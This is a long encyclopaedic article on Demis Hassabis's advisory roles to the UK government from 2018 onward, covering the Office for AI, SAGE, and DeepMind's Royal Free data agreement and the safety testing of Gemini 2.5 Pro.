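# Demis Hassabis as adviser to the UK Office for AI from 2018

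## The Office for AI and the appointment of June 2018

On 26 June 2018 the UK government named Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, as an adviser to its new Office for Artificial Intelligence. Two government departments had set up the office to carry out the national AI strategy. Matt Hancock, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announced the appointment. Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, whose department shared the office with Hancock's, endorsed it.

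According to *Demis Hassabis*, a profile on the website of Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, DeepMind started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it became part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018 DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go. (Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.) Hassabis had come to AI through computer games and neuroscience. He coded the game Theme Park at 17, founded a games studio and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. In 2018 he received a CBE and became a Fellow of the Royal Society. He was both a decorated British scientist and the head of an American company's subsidiary, and people have judged his appointment differently depending on which role they had in mind.

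The appointment was announced on 26 June 2018. Hassabis posted about the role on Twitter that day, and the Jersey Evening Post reproduced his message within hours in *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* (2018). The trade association techUK (2018) welcomed the news on 27 June. Bailiwick Express' *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* is the same 2018 report, but it appears under a banner reading 11 January 2025 and a label that puts the story six months earlier. It could easily be confused with a separate arrangement, made under a different government, that was announced the same week as the banner date. On 14 January 2025, the venture capitalist Matt Clifford joined the government as its AI Opportunities Advisor and Hassabis agreed to lend his expertise as well, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Investor Clifford, Google DeepMind's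 Hassabis to advise UK on AI*.

### Where the Office for AI came from

The appointment followed about fifteen months of policy-making. In March 2017 the government announced an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry, led by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the company BenevolentTech. The government presented their proposals on 15 October (UK government, 2017). *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, usually known as the Hall–Pesenti review, recommended improving the institutions that support AI, training more people and making data easier to access.

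Six weeks later, on 27 November, ministers published the Industrial Strategy, a white paper on raising the country's productivity. It set out four "Grand Challenges", broad areas in which ministers thought Britain could lead the world: AI and the data economy, the future of mobility, clean growth and the ageing society. The Office for AI was already part of the plan. UKAuthority's *GovTech Catalyst to promote AI in public sector*, written the next day, describes the Office working with another new body to bring AI into public services, alongside a push for faster adoption in six areas of business, from cyber security to agricultural technology.

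The two departments then advertised for a deputy director to run it, on a two-year contract at £65,000 to £80,000, according to UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge*. Computer Weekly connected the vacancy with the £500 million for technology in that autumn's Budget and with the government's hopes for AI as a source of growth after Brexit. Some accounts date the Office from November 2017 and others from early 2018. Ministers most likely announced it in the white paper and staffed it over the following months, since their timetable scheduled the Office to be formally established in the second quarter of 2018.

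That timetable comes from the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018), published on 26 April. A sector deal was an agreement between the government and an industry on what each would do to raise productivity. The AI deal was worth up to £0.95 billion, including up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets. The total excluded a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. The UK government (2018) rounded the package to "almost £1billion" in a ministerial statement the same day, and by June officials were writing £1 billion. The figure combined money from government, companies and universities, so it is a poor guide to what the taxpayer spent.

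In the deal, ministers named DeepMind first among the "biggest names in the business" already based in Britain, and described the planned London headquarters of its owner, Alphabet, with room for 7,000 staff, as a vote of confidence in British research. Pesenti, who had changed jobs since the review, co-signed the foreword as Facebook's vice president of AI, alongside Hall and the two secretaries of state. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists DeepMind among 18 organisations that had paid for extra master's places in AI or provided work placements since April 2019. The sums were probably small for a company of Google's size, but Hassabis was advising the unit in charge of a deal to which his own company contributed.

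The UK government called the Office for AI a "delivery body". Its staff were to implement the Sector Deal and the wider AI strategy, agree a plan and measures of success for each part of the deal, and review progress. They were also to support the AI Council, a committee of outside experts from industry and academia that lasted until June 2023. The chain of command was slightly odd, because civil servants would report regularly to this council, which would oversee the delivery of a deal with industry, while ministers kept the right to hold "challenge sessions" on progress.

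The Office's job changed little in the next few years. In June 2019, its staff visited Southampton to talk with researchers and start a placement scheme for doctoral students. The University of Southampton's *The UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence visits Southampton* (2019) describes the Office as a joint unit responsible for carrying out the AI and Data Grand Challenge. Later, when the Office was responsible for the newer National AI Strategy, its staff still described their mission in *Showcasing Artificial Intelligence in the United Kingdom* as driving "responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies".

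The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in February 2023, absorbed the Office into its AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026. DSIT's work is now split between a new business, innovation, science and trade department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page.

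### What the government announced

Most of what the public learned about the role in June 2018 came from one press release, which the UK government headed *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. It describes the job in a single sentence, which says Hassabis would provide "expert industry guidance" to help the country build the "skills and capability" it needed to capitalise on AI's social and economic potential. The notes at the end list his many scientific honours, but the word "industry" in the job description presents him as someone from business helping the state to grow a business sector.

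The release gives only what Hancock was "expected to say" in a speech in London that day. He claimed that Britain had "the world's best AI company" and was ahead of other countries in using AI in government. He did not name the company, but he almost certainly meant DeepMind, since he was announcing Hassabis's appointment. If so, he was describing as British a company that Google had owned for four years.

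The release does not mention Google, but press coverage did. The release describes DeepMind as a "leading AI research company" in the main text and a "neuroscience-inspired AI company" in the notes. Trendall, in *Government names DeepMind chief as top AI adviser*, called the firm "Google-owned", and Flood (2018) put Google in the headline, *Google AI expert tapped as adviser*. The omission seems more like salesmanship than concealment, since a story about British leadership in AI is more appealing without a Californian parent company, and the same two departments had written openly about DeepMind's parent in the Sector Deal two months before. Still, a reader with only the official text would not have known that the new adviser worked for one of the largest technology companies in the world.

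Hassabis called himself "a proud Londoner", praised British universities and start-ups, and said he was excited about the part the UK could play in "making the case globally for AI's safe and ethical deployment". In his tweet, he expressed the hope of keeping the country at the forefront of "safe & ethical AI". Safety was thus part of the announcement from the first day, but it was Hassabis who raised it. The government did not mention it when describing his duties, and Hassabis was describing a role for Britain, which is vaguer than a task for himself.

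### Three appointments and a separate ethics body

Hancock's announcement gave roles to three people, and later accounts have tended to confuse them. Only Hassabis had a post attached to the Office for AI. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, a company that put businesses in touch with AI experts, became chair and spokesperson of the AI Council and the government's AI Business Champion. Wendy Hall, who had recently finished her review, became Skills Champion. The two champions were to lead the AI and data Grand Challenge alongside ministers, which in practice meant bringing in views from industry and raising the challenge's profile.

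UKAuthority's *Appointments endorse need for cross sector AI collaboration* opens by saying that the three had been recruited "to head" the Office. This was wrong, because the departments had advertised that job for a civil servant. Officials also blurred the roles in their 2021 list of achievements under the Sector Deal, where one sentence links all three names to the creation of the AI Council, as though Hassabis's post had been part of it. The distinction matters for judging his influence, because Goldstaub chaired a committee with a published purpose and both she and Hall had public-facing work to do, while Hassabis had only a title and the one-sentence description above.

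The government assigned ethics to a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose chair, Roger Taylor, it had confirmed shortly before. The Centre was to advise on "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data, including for AI", and to work with and advise existing regulators, which the release mentions nowhere else. Everything the release sets out for Hassabis, Goldstaub and Hall concerns skills, growth, the adoption of AI by businesses or Britain's standing abroad. Goldstaub did mention "responsible adoption" and data ethics, but as ways to boost innovation and funding. Going by the announcement, Hassabis had no regulatory task, and a critic who says that the government invited DeepMind to write the rules for AI is wrong.

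The division of labour was less clean inside government, however. The Office for AI's remit was mainly promotional, but its staff also had a hand in the early thinking about rules. A House of Lords committee on AI had advised against blanket regulation "at this stage" and wanted the Office, together with Taylor's Centre, to look for gaps that existing regulators could not cover. Ministers agreed that same month in the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They added that both bodies would support a new ministerial working group to identify where regulation needed to adapt to technologies such as AI.

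The peers worried about the "increasing consolidation of power and influence by a select few" large overseas technology companies, and about smaller firms that could not get good datasets. Ministers answered that the Office, the Centre and the AI Council would explore how a range of businesses could use public data fairly, without favouring any one of them. DeepMind had an obvious interest in the answer, since it already worked with NHS patient data through an agreement with the Royal Free London hospital trust. The peers had cited that agreement as a controversy that must not be repeated.

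The documents of 2018 establish that the unit Hassabis advised dealt with regulation and access to data. The government's public description of his role neither included these subjects nor ruled them out, and none of this evidence shows that he was present when civil servants discussed them. The Lords committee had asked for more clarity than this, warning that the new bodies would succeed only if everyone knew what each of them was for.

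## What the adviser role involved, and what is known of its use

The UK government announced Hassabis's post without publishing any terms beyond the promise of "expert industry guidance". Its press release does not state his length of service, hours or pay, which official or minister he would report to, or what he should do when a question before the Office for AI involved Google's business. Web searches found no terms of reference, parliamentary answers or freedom of information releases about the post, though such papers may still be in departmental files. The government's published lists of ministers' meetings might also record some of the work, but an entry for a meeting with DeepMind would not by itself show whether Hassabis attended as an adviser or as a chief executive.

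A year later, the UK government's progress report *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) mentioned him again. It runs to some twenty pages and names him once, as "the Advisor to the Office for AI", in a sentence about setting up the AI Council. It describes the Office's own work at more length. Staff had helped to run three trials of data trusts, in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations share. They were writing guidelines with the World Economic Forum on buying AI, and had announced a £110 million package for skills. Wendy Hall spoke at the launch of that package, and she and Tabitha Goldstaub worked with the Office on a workshop about diversity in AI. The report credits Hassabis with no part in any of this. He evidently still held the title in 2019, but the report doesn't show how active he was, since private advice to civil servants would leave little for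 it to list.

The UK government's profile page for Hassabis lists one previous role, "Commissioner", and omits the Office for AI. The omission means little, because the biography on the same page is badly out of date and still describes him as a vice president of engineering at Google DeepMind.

### The National Infrastructure Commission

Hassabis became an interim commissioner at the National Infrastructure Commission on 30 October 2015. The commission advised ministers on long-term needs in transport, energy, water and digital networks. In April 2017 the government asked him to stay until October 2020 (National Infrastructure Commission, 2017).

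The terms of Hassabis's role at the National Infrastructure Commission are public. According to the Commission's *Commissioner remuneration*, he received £20,000 a year for two days' work a month. His written duties were to give "expert, impartial advice", to help shape a national assessment of infrastructure, and to follow a code of conduct that included rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission kept an online register of its members' interests. Its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 March 2019* (2019) shows that each commissioner attended between nine and twelve of the year's thirteen meetings.

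Hassabis is not in that list because he had resigned. The National Infrastructure Commission published his correspondence with its chair under the heading *Dr Demis Hassabis's resignation as Commissioner*, but the notice gives no date or reason. On the Commission's news page, the notice appears between two items that help date it. The earlier item covers reactions to *Data for the Public Good*, a study of new technology in infrastructure, which the *Annual Monitoring Report 2018* (National Infrastructure Commission, 2018) dates to December 2017. The later item, released on 8 January 2018, announced that Sir John Armitt would lead the Commission for the time being. Hassabis therefore resigned around the turn of the year, almost three years early and about six months before he became adviser to the Office for AI.

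The difference in paperwork may partly reflect the difference between the two bodies. The Commission was an executive agency of the Treasury and had to lay its own accounts before Parliament, while the Office for AI was a small unit inside two departments. Still, ministers had already appointed Hassabis to an advisory post with a published fee, term and conduct rules, and could have used it as a model.

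### One meeting of SAGE

Hassabis's best-documented advice to the government concerned Covid-19. On 18 March 2020, five days before Britain's first lockdown, he attended a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers scientific advice in a crisis. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had invited him. In *Questionnaire*, his written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hassabis said that he attended in his "personal capacity as a senior British scientist" with expertise in AI, data analysis and modelling. He did not connect the invitation with the Office for AI.

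By his own account, he urged SAGE and the government to learn from countries that were further into the pandemic, such as Italy and South Korea. He agreed with the others present that Britain was only a few weeks behind Italy, with cases growing at a similar rate. He thought that if the government was going to bring in measures to protect the NHS, it should do so decisively and early. He told the inquiry that SAGE should have had more public health experts, particularly at the start.

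Hassabis also gave advice less formally. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, sent him and the mathematician Timothy Gowers a few research papers prepared for SAGE, and wanted their comments to inform his own view of the group's discussions. Hassabis, who gave these details at the request of a public inquiry, recalled replying that it was surprising to find no international comparisons in the papers. This private advice to one of the most powerful people in Downing Street is probably better evidence of how a well-connected scientist can be heard in government than his attendance at a single large meeting.

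After the meeting, the president of the Royal Society invited Hassabis to join the steering committee of DELVE, a project that compared how countries were handling the virus. He gave its scientists direction and criticism but did not draft their reports, which went to SAGE and are public.

When his attendance came to light, some people doubted that he had acted only in a personal capacity and suspected a link with DeepMind's earlier use of hospital records. Google denied that his presence had anything to do with confidential patient data, The London Economic reported. The company had to answer for a meeting he attended as a private scientist, which suggests how hard it was for him to act separately from his job.

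### DeepMind's seat on the AI Council

The AI Council was a more open channel between DeepMind and the Office for AI. The government published the council's terms of reference, minutes and membership. The first list of members, in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* of May 2019, has 21 people besides the chair, Goldstaub. One was Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg. Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind executive, was later a member.

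Members sat "as individuals, and not explicitly as affiliates of their organisations", according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. Between the two published lists, five members left, including Suleyman and people from Microsoft, the BBC and the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Two joined, Ibrahim and Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT. Of the departing members' organisations, only DeepMind had a new person on the later list. Officials may have wanted Ibrahim for her own expertise, but from the outside it looks as though DeepMind had a seat on the council to fill, which would fit awkwardly with the rule that members sat as individuals.

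The Council's task was also wider than the one the government had announced for Hassabis. Its members advised the Office for AI and the rest of government on priorities and problems in AI policy, and studied how organisations could share data safely and fairly. Paul Scully, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that they had advised on the National AI Strategy and a white paper about AI regulation. So the clearest public evidence that a DeepMind executive held a post dealing with regulation concerns Suleyman's and Ibrahim's seat, not Hassabis's advisory role. That seat was one of about twenty, and a list of members cannot show whose view prevailed.

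The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Scully explained that its members' terms of up to three years had ended and that DSIT wanted a wider group of experts. The department invited the outgoing members to join that group as individual advisers. This may well have brought in more varied opinions, but separate conversations are harder for outsiders to follow than a committee that publishes minutes.

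### How the post ended

The Office for AI later became part of DSIT. The exact month is unclear because the UK government's notice of the change gives no date. The government does not appear to have announced an end to Hassabis's role, which most likely lapsed when the Office lost its separate identity, if not earlier.

Responsibility for AI strategy moved again on 24 July 2026, when ministers gave it to a new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Lord Vallance, who had invited Hassabis to SAGE six years earlier, chairs the taskforce.

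### January 2025: two advisers, one set of terms

Hassabis arguably returned as a government adviser on 13 January 2025, though the arrangement was loose. That morning Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched a plan for AI written by the investor Matt Clifford. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he announced that Clifford was joining his team in Downing Street and said he was delighted that the "inspiring, Nobel Prize-winner" Hassabis "is providing his expertise to the government as well". He did not give Hassabis a title or task, call the arrangement an appointment, or say anything else about it.

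Starmer had already cited DeepMind as an example of what AI could do for biology. He also promised a twentyfold increase in public computing power, a clear copyright regime and safe access to the NHS for research. An AI company with a large health programme had a stake in most of these promises, whatever Hassabis was advising on.

The UK government set out Clifford's terms much more fully in *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), published the same day. He was to advise on policies to help the AI sector grow, on attracting talent and on strengthening Britain's own AI capability, and to act as an ambassador to leading AI companies. He reported to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary of state, and the role was unpaid. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, confirmed to Parliament in *Matt Clifford* (2025) that ministers had appointed him directly.

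The UK government also published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), which gives a one-year term, lists about forty direct investments and sets out fifteen conditions. Clifford could make no new investments in AI companies during his term. He had to recuse himself when officials discussed anything in which he had a financial interest, and to stay out of public procurement decisions. He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI consultancy, for no more than it was worth when he signed, and had sold it by February 2025. For ten weeks after his term, he was to take no part in investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the firm he ran.

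In December 2025 the DSIT minister Ian Murray gave Parliament a list of what the UK government presented as all the department's direct ministerial appointments. Hassabis is not on it. The list includes Clifford, at one day a week, and Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind, one of three "AI Ambassadors" who give two days a year. It has at least one error, since it starts Clifford's term a year too early, but it includes such small commitments that Hassabis's absence probably means he held no appointment of this kind. Starmer seems to have been describing an informal understanding.

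The contrast makes the government look slightly better than it should. DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) is a reply to a freedom of information request for Clifford's interests in his previous role as author of the plan. Officials put the declaration online on the day they replied. Democracy for Sale, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, reported that the later register was incomplete because Clifford had left out a position with an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt. Clifford answered that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no advisory board meetings and that he had given no advice on any AI company.

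Clifford's next job raised a problem that the fifteen conditions had not covered. He took what Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, called a "global lobbying role" with the American AI developer Anthropic, and meant to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

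That last question applies at least as strongly to Hassabis. An investor with forty holdings can declare them, sell one and sit out a discussion about another. Hassabis's employer was already widely known, so the public would have learned little from a register. But Google had an interest in skills, data, computing power and regulation, and an adviser who withdrew from discussions of all four would have had almost nothing left to advise on.

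### The handover of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* suggests the change was less abrupt than it looked.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo to staff in which he wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, felt "close at hand". He wanted to hand over operations so that he could "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come". He did not say whether he meant to do this through governments. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more definite plan to spend more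 time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he also leads.

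## DeepMind's agreements with the NHS and the government

DeepMind's agreements with public bodies are far better documented than Hassabis's advice, which left few written records. Under the early agreements, NHS hospitals gave the company patient data in return for software or research. Under the later ones, the company offers the government its AI models for safety testing, science and public services. The best-known agreement, with a London hospital trust, led to a ruling that the trust had broken the law. Officials were still arguing about the agreement when ministers made Hassabis an adviser in June 2018.

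### The Royal Free and the Streams app

In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, approached DeepMind about software for acute kidney injury. This sudden kidney damage causes few symptoms at first and contributes to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), by a legal researcher and a journalist, gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on the contracts, official correspondence and replies to freedom of information requests.

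On 29 September 2015 the trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK, meant to last two years. The trust would supply records that identified each patient, including every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, five years of blood tests, and files from emergency and critical care. On 18 November the trust began sending the data to servers that Google had hired from another company. The records covered about 1.6 million people.

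In return, DeepMind would build an app, later named Streams, to alert a doctor or nurse by phone when a blood test suggested kidney injury. Streams applied a formula that NHS England had already published for all hospitals, and did not use AI. DeepMind contributed a way to get the result to the right person quickly. The agreement mentioned no payment.

The agreement allowed much more than a kidney app, however. It let DeepMind build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not rule out using AI on the records, and it had no terms on keeping them separate from Google's other data. In January 2016 the two sides also signed a non-binding memorandum about a wider partnership. The trust hoped for "reputational gain" from working with a famous partner. DeepMind wanted a place to test its products and, above all, data for machine learning research.

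Hardly anyone outside the two organisations checked the arrangement. DeepMind filled in a standard self-assessment of its computer security, and NHS Digital reviewed it in December, after the data had been transferred. Neither side consulted the data protection regulator, the body that approves health research or the regulator of medical devices. The two sides began a privacy assessment nine days after signing the agreement, and nobody told the patients. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer that April.

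### Who was at fault

The trust's legal argument was that patients had given "implied consent for direct care", the ordinary rule that lets a surgeon pass a patient's notes to a nurse without asking. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the NHS and ministers on the confidentiality of patient data, rejected this argument in October 2016. In a letter to the Information Commissioner, *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), she pointed out that clinicians were not yet treating anyone with Streams. The trust had only run small tests of a prototype. She also found that the trust had sent DeepMind blood results from GPs that the published contract did not cover, and she wanted to suggest that the trust take the data back.

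Caldicott had no statutory powers at the time, so this was only an opinion. She repeated it to the trust in February 2017, and it became public in May, when Sky News obtained her letter. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) contains the phrase "inappropriate legal basis", which later coverage picked up. Royal Free London replied that her objection concerned a testing period that had ended, and that she had raised no issue with clinicians' current use of the app, Streams, which had gone into service that January.

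On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. It made no such finding against DeepMind or Google. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) said the trust had breached at least four of the Act's eight principles. Another firm, Lewis Silkin, noted that the trust had not shown why it needed 1.6 million people's records to test whether an app was safe.

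The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and pay for an outside audit. It did not fine the trust, though it could have fined it up to £500,000.

Only the trust was at fault because the law distinguishes between a "data controller", which decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties, and a "data processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The ICO accepted that the trust was the controller and DeepMind a processor. The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to the regulators in June 2016, announced the ruling under the title *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). The title describes the deal fairly but is easy to misread as a verdict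 on the company.

Lawyers at A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", since most of the ICO's criticisms would have applied if the trust had built the app itself. They are probably right about the ruling, but they overlook why so many people cared, which is that the records went to a company owned by Google.

In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) said DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and people's fears about a big technology firm working in health. They wrote "We got that wrong" about having treated Streams as a tool for clinicians rather than something that should be accountable to patients and the public. They also admitted that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed and that DeepMind should have publicised the work from the start. By then, DeepMind and the Royal Free had replaced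 the agreement with a longer contract, signed in November 2016, and DeepMind had begun publishing its contracts with other trusts.

One patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the whole group of about 1.6 million patients. The Court of Appeal ruled against him on 11 December 2024 (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that he lost because he could not show that every person in such a large group had a realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy. The claim failed because such a varied group could not sue together, so the judgment does not endorse the transfer.

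### Powles and Hodson against DeepMind

Powles and Hodson published their article in March 2017, before the ICO ruled. They objected mainly to the scale of the transfer. By the trust's figure, kidney injury affected about one in six inpatients, so most of the people whose records DeepMind held would never need the app. Some had left the hospital years before, and some had died. Powles and Hodson argued that if a company could hold all these records in case one of the patients fell ill, it could hold the records of every NHS patient for the same reason.

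They also doubted that DeepMind was only a processor. It was deciding for itself how to store, structure and analyse the data, and the agreement did not clearly restrict it to the trust's instructions. They thought it was arguably a joint controller, which would have made it legally answerable along with the trust. Caldicott had also thought that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers.

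DeepMind's staff and advisers answered in the same journal with a letter and 47 points of disagreement. They argued that a hospital cannot know which patients will come back and that a doctor who receives an alert needs the patient's history. They compared Streams to the commercial software in a GP surgery, which holds the records of every registered patient, whether or not they are ill. They also complained that the article focused on an agreement that DeepMind had already replaced.

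In *Response to DeepMind*, Powles and Hodson (2018) reprinted these objections and replied to each. They said they had never accused DeepMind of misusing the records or Google of looking at them, but had complained that nothing in the contract would have prevented either. DeepMind said it had built the app without patient data and tested it on a small sample, so they asked why it had needed everyone's records. They added that the ICO had accepted DeepMind's description of itself as a processor without giving evidence for it. They had also learned that DeepMind's former strategy lead had written to the medicines regulator about Verily, another Alphabet company, which made them doubt how separate DeepMind was from the rest of the group.

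DeepMind's comparison with GP software is reasonable for an app in daily use, because an alert without any patient history would be much less helpful. The comparison does not justify DeepMind holding the records for the fourteen months before January 2017, when no clinician was relying on the app. Powles and Hodson were clearly right that the contract was too loose, and DeepMind had largely said so itself.

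### The months around the appointment

On 13 June 2018, thirteen days before ministers named Hassabis as adviser, the Royal Free published the audit that the ICO had required. According to Royal Free London, the law firm Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used patient data only to provide the app. King (2018) agreed to three recommendations on DeepMind's behalf in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*. One was to end the 2016 memorandum, which set out much wider plans.

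Linklaters had judged confidentiality partly by whether sharing the data would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. Caldicott disagreed in a letter of 21 August, arguing that the test should be what patients would expect and that recent case law supported this (National Data Guardian, 2018). She still held that testing an app on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care, though she welcomed the evidence that Streams helped clinicians spot patients in need of attention. The ICO closed the matter in July 2019, telling the trust that it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams used data at that time.

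DeepMind's own review panel also reported in June 2018. The company had invited these outsiders to examine its work when it launched its health division in February 2016. The members signed no confidentiality agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind announced the panel two months before New Scientist's story, though some news reports have described it as a response to the Royal Free controversy.

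By 2018 the Royal Free was one of several NHS partners, and three other trusts had agreed to use Streams. DeepMind was also doing research with Moorfields Eye Hospital on eye scans, with University College London Hospitals on planning radiotherapy, and with a Cancer Research UK centre on breast screening. These research projects used records with identifying details removed. Powles and Hodson acknowledged that DeepMind had handled its early research deals better, with prior approval and clear limits on the data. In return for Moorfields' participation, DeepMind cleaned up the hospital's archive of scans, and the hospital kept control of the improved version and could share it with other researchers.

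The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) praised much of this, especially the company's work with patients, but was more worried about money and ownership. DeepMind Health had not explained how it meant to make a profit, and the panel warned that people would suspect a hidden motive until it did. Hospitals might become locked into its systems, although its use of open technical standards reduced that risk. The panel also asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if its managers left or Alphabet overruled them. Many of those promises went beyond what the law required, so a new owner or chief executive could drop them. The panel wanted the company to specify which data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet, and to find ways of making its commitments last.

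DeepMind replied on 15 June. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, said that the company was still developing its business model and had not charged for the early work because it first wanted to show that its technology helped. He promised more clarity about the contracts, under which hospitals kept full control of their data. He did not say how DeepMind would keep its promises if Alphabet decided against them.

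Five months later, on 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They said Google's size would help the app reach more hospitals and that patient data would stay under the hospitals' "strict control". The Royal Free gave the same assurance about patient data and said that nothing would change without its consent, according to Digital Health's *Royal Free*. The trust consented and moved its contract to Google Health UK in September 2019.

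The move also ended the review panel, Research Professional News reported. DeepMind said a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Some members had reportedly questioned how much information they could see and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

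None of this shows that Google misused any records. But DeepMind had publicly promised that Royal Free data would never be linked to "Google accounts, products or services", and Streams was now a Google product. Hassabis put his name to the change while he was advising a government unit that dealt with access to public data. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that Google shut Streams down in 2021, when the Royal Free was almost the only trust still using it.

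### Safety testing and the Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

The later agreements concern DeepMind's models more than the public's data. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced AI models for the UK government. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier versions of its main family of models, Gemini. The institute gets to see systems that few outsiders can examine closely, and the company gets expert testing and can tell customers that a government has checked its work.

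At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to test their models for serious risks before release, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the results and any government involvement. They could withhold sensitive commercial details from the public but were to share them with the government of their home country, which for Google is the United States, not Britain.

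Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, Google published a short "model card", the document in which it usually summarises safety tests, 22 days later and a fuller one on 28 April. When Fortune asked in April whether AISI had tested the model, Google's spokesperson did not answer the question.

On 29 August, about 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter to Hassabis. They included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK, which published the text as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI and had asked supporters to write to their MPs. The signatories wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company labels it "experimental". They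 also wanted a timetable for safety reports, and the names of each model's outside testers with the dates of their work.

Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its commitments. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company's models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company thus finally confirmed that AISI had tested the model, but did not say when. It had apparently not given AISI access before the release.

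The parliamentarians had a stronger case on openness than on testing. The words "as appropriate" leave a company a lot of room to decide when outsiders should see a model. But Google had also promised to say how governments were involved, and it provided only one sentence about this, after five months and a public letter.

Ministers had already responded mildly. On 24 June, an MP or peer had asked DSIT whether it would discuss with Google the company's compliance. Feryal Clark, the DSIT minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in regular discussions with Google DeepMind and other developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's new safety framework but did not say whether the company had complied. AISI relied on companies' goodwill for access, which may have made ministers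 reluctant to criticise one publicly.

### The memorandum of December 2025

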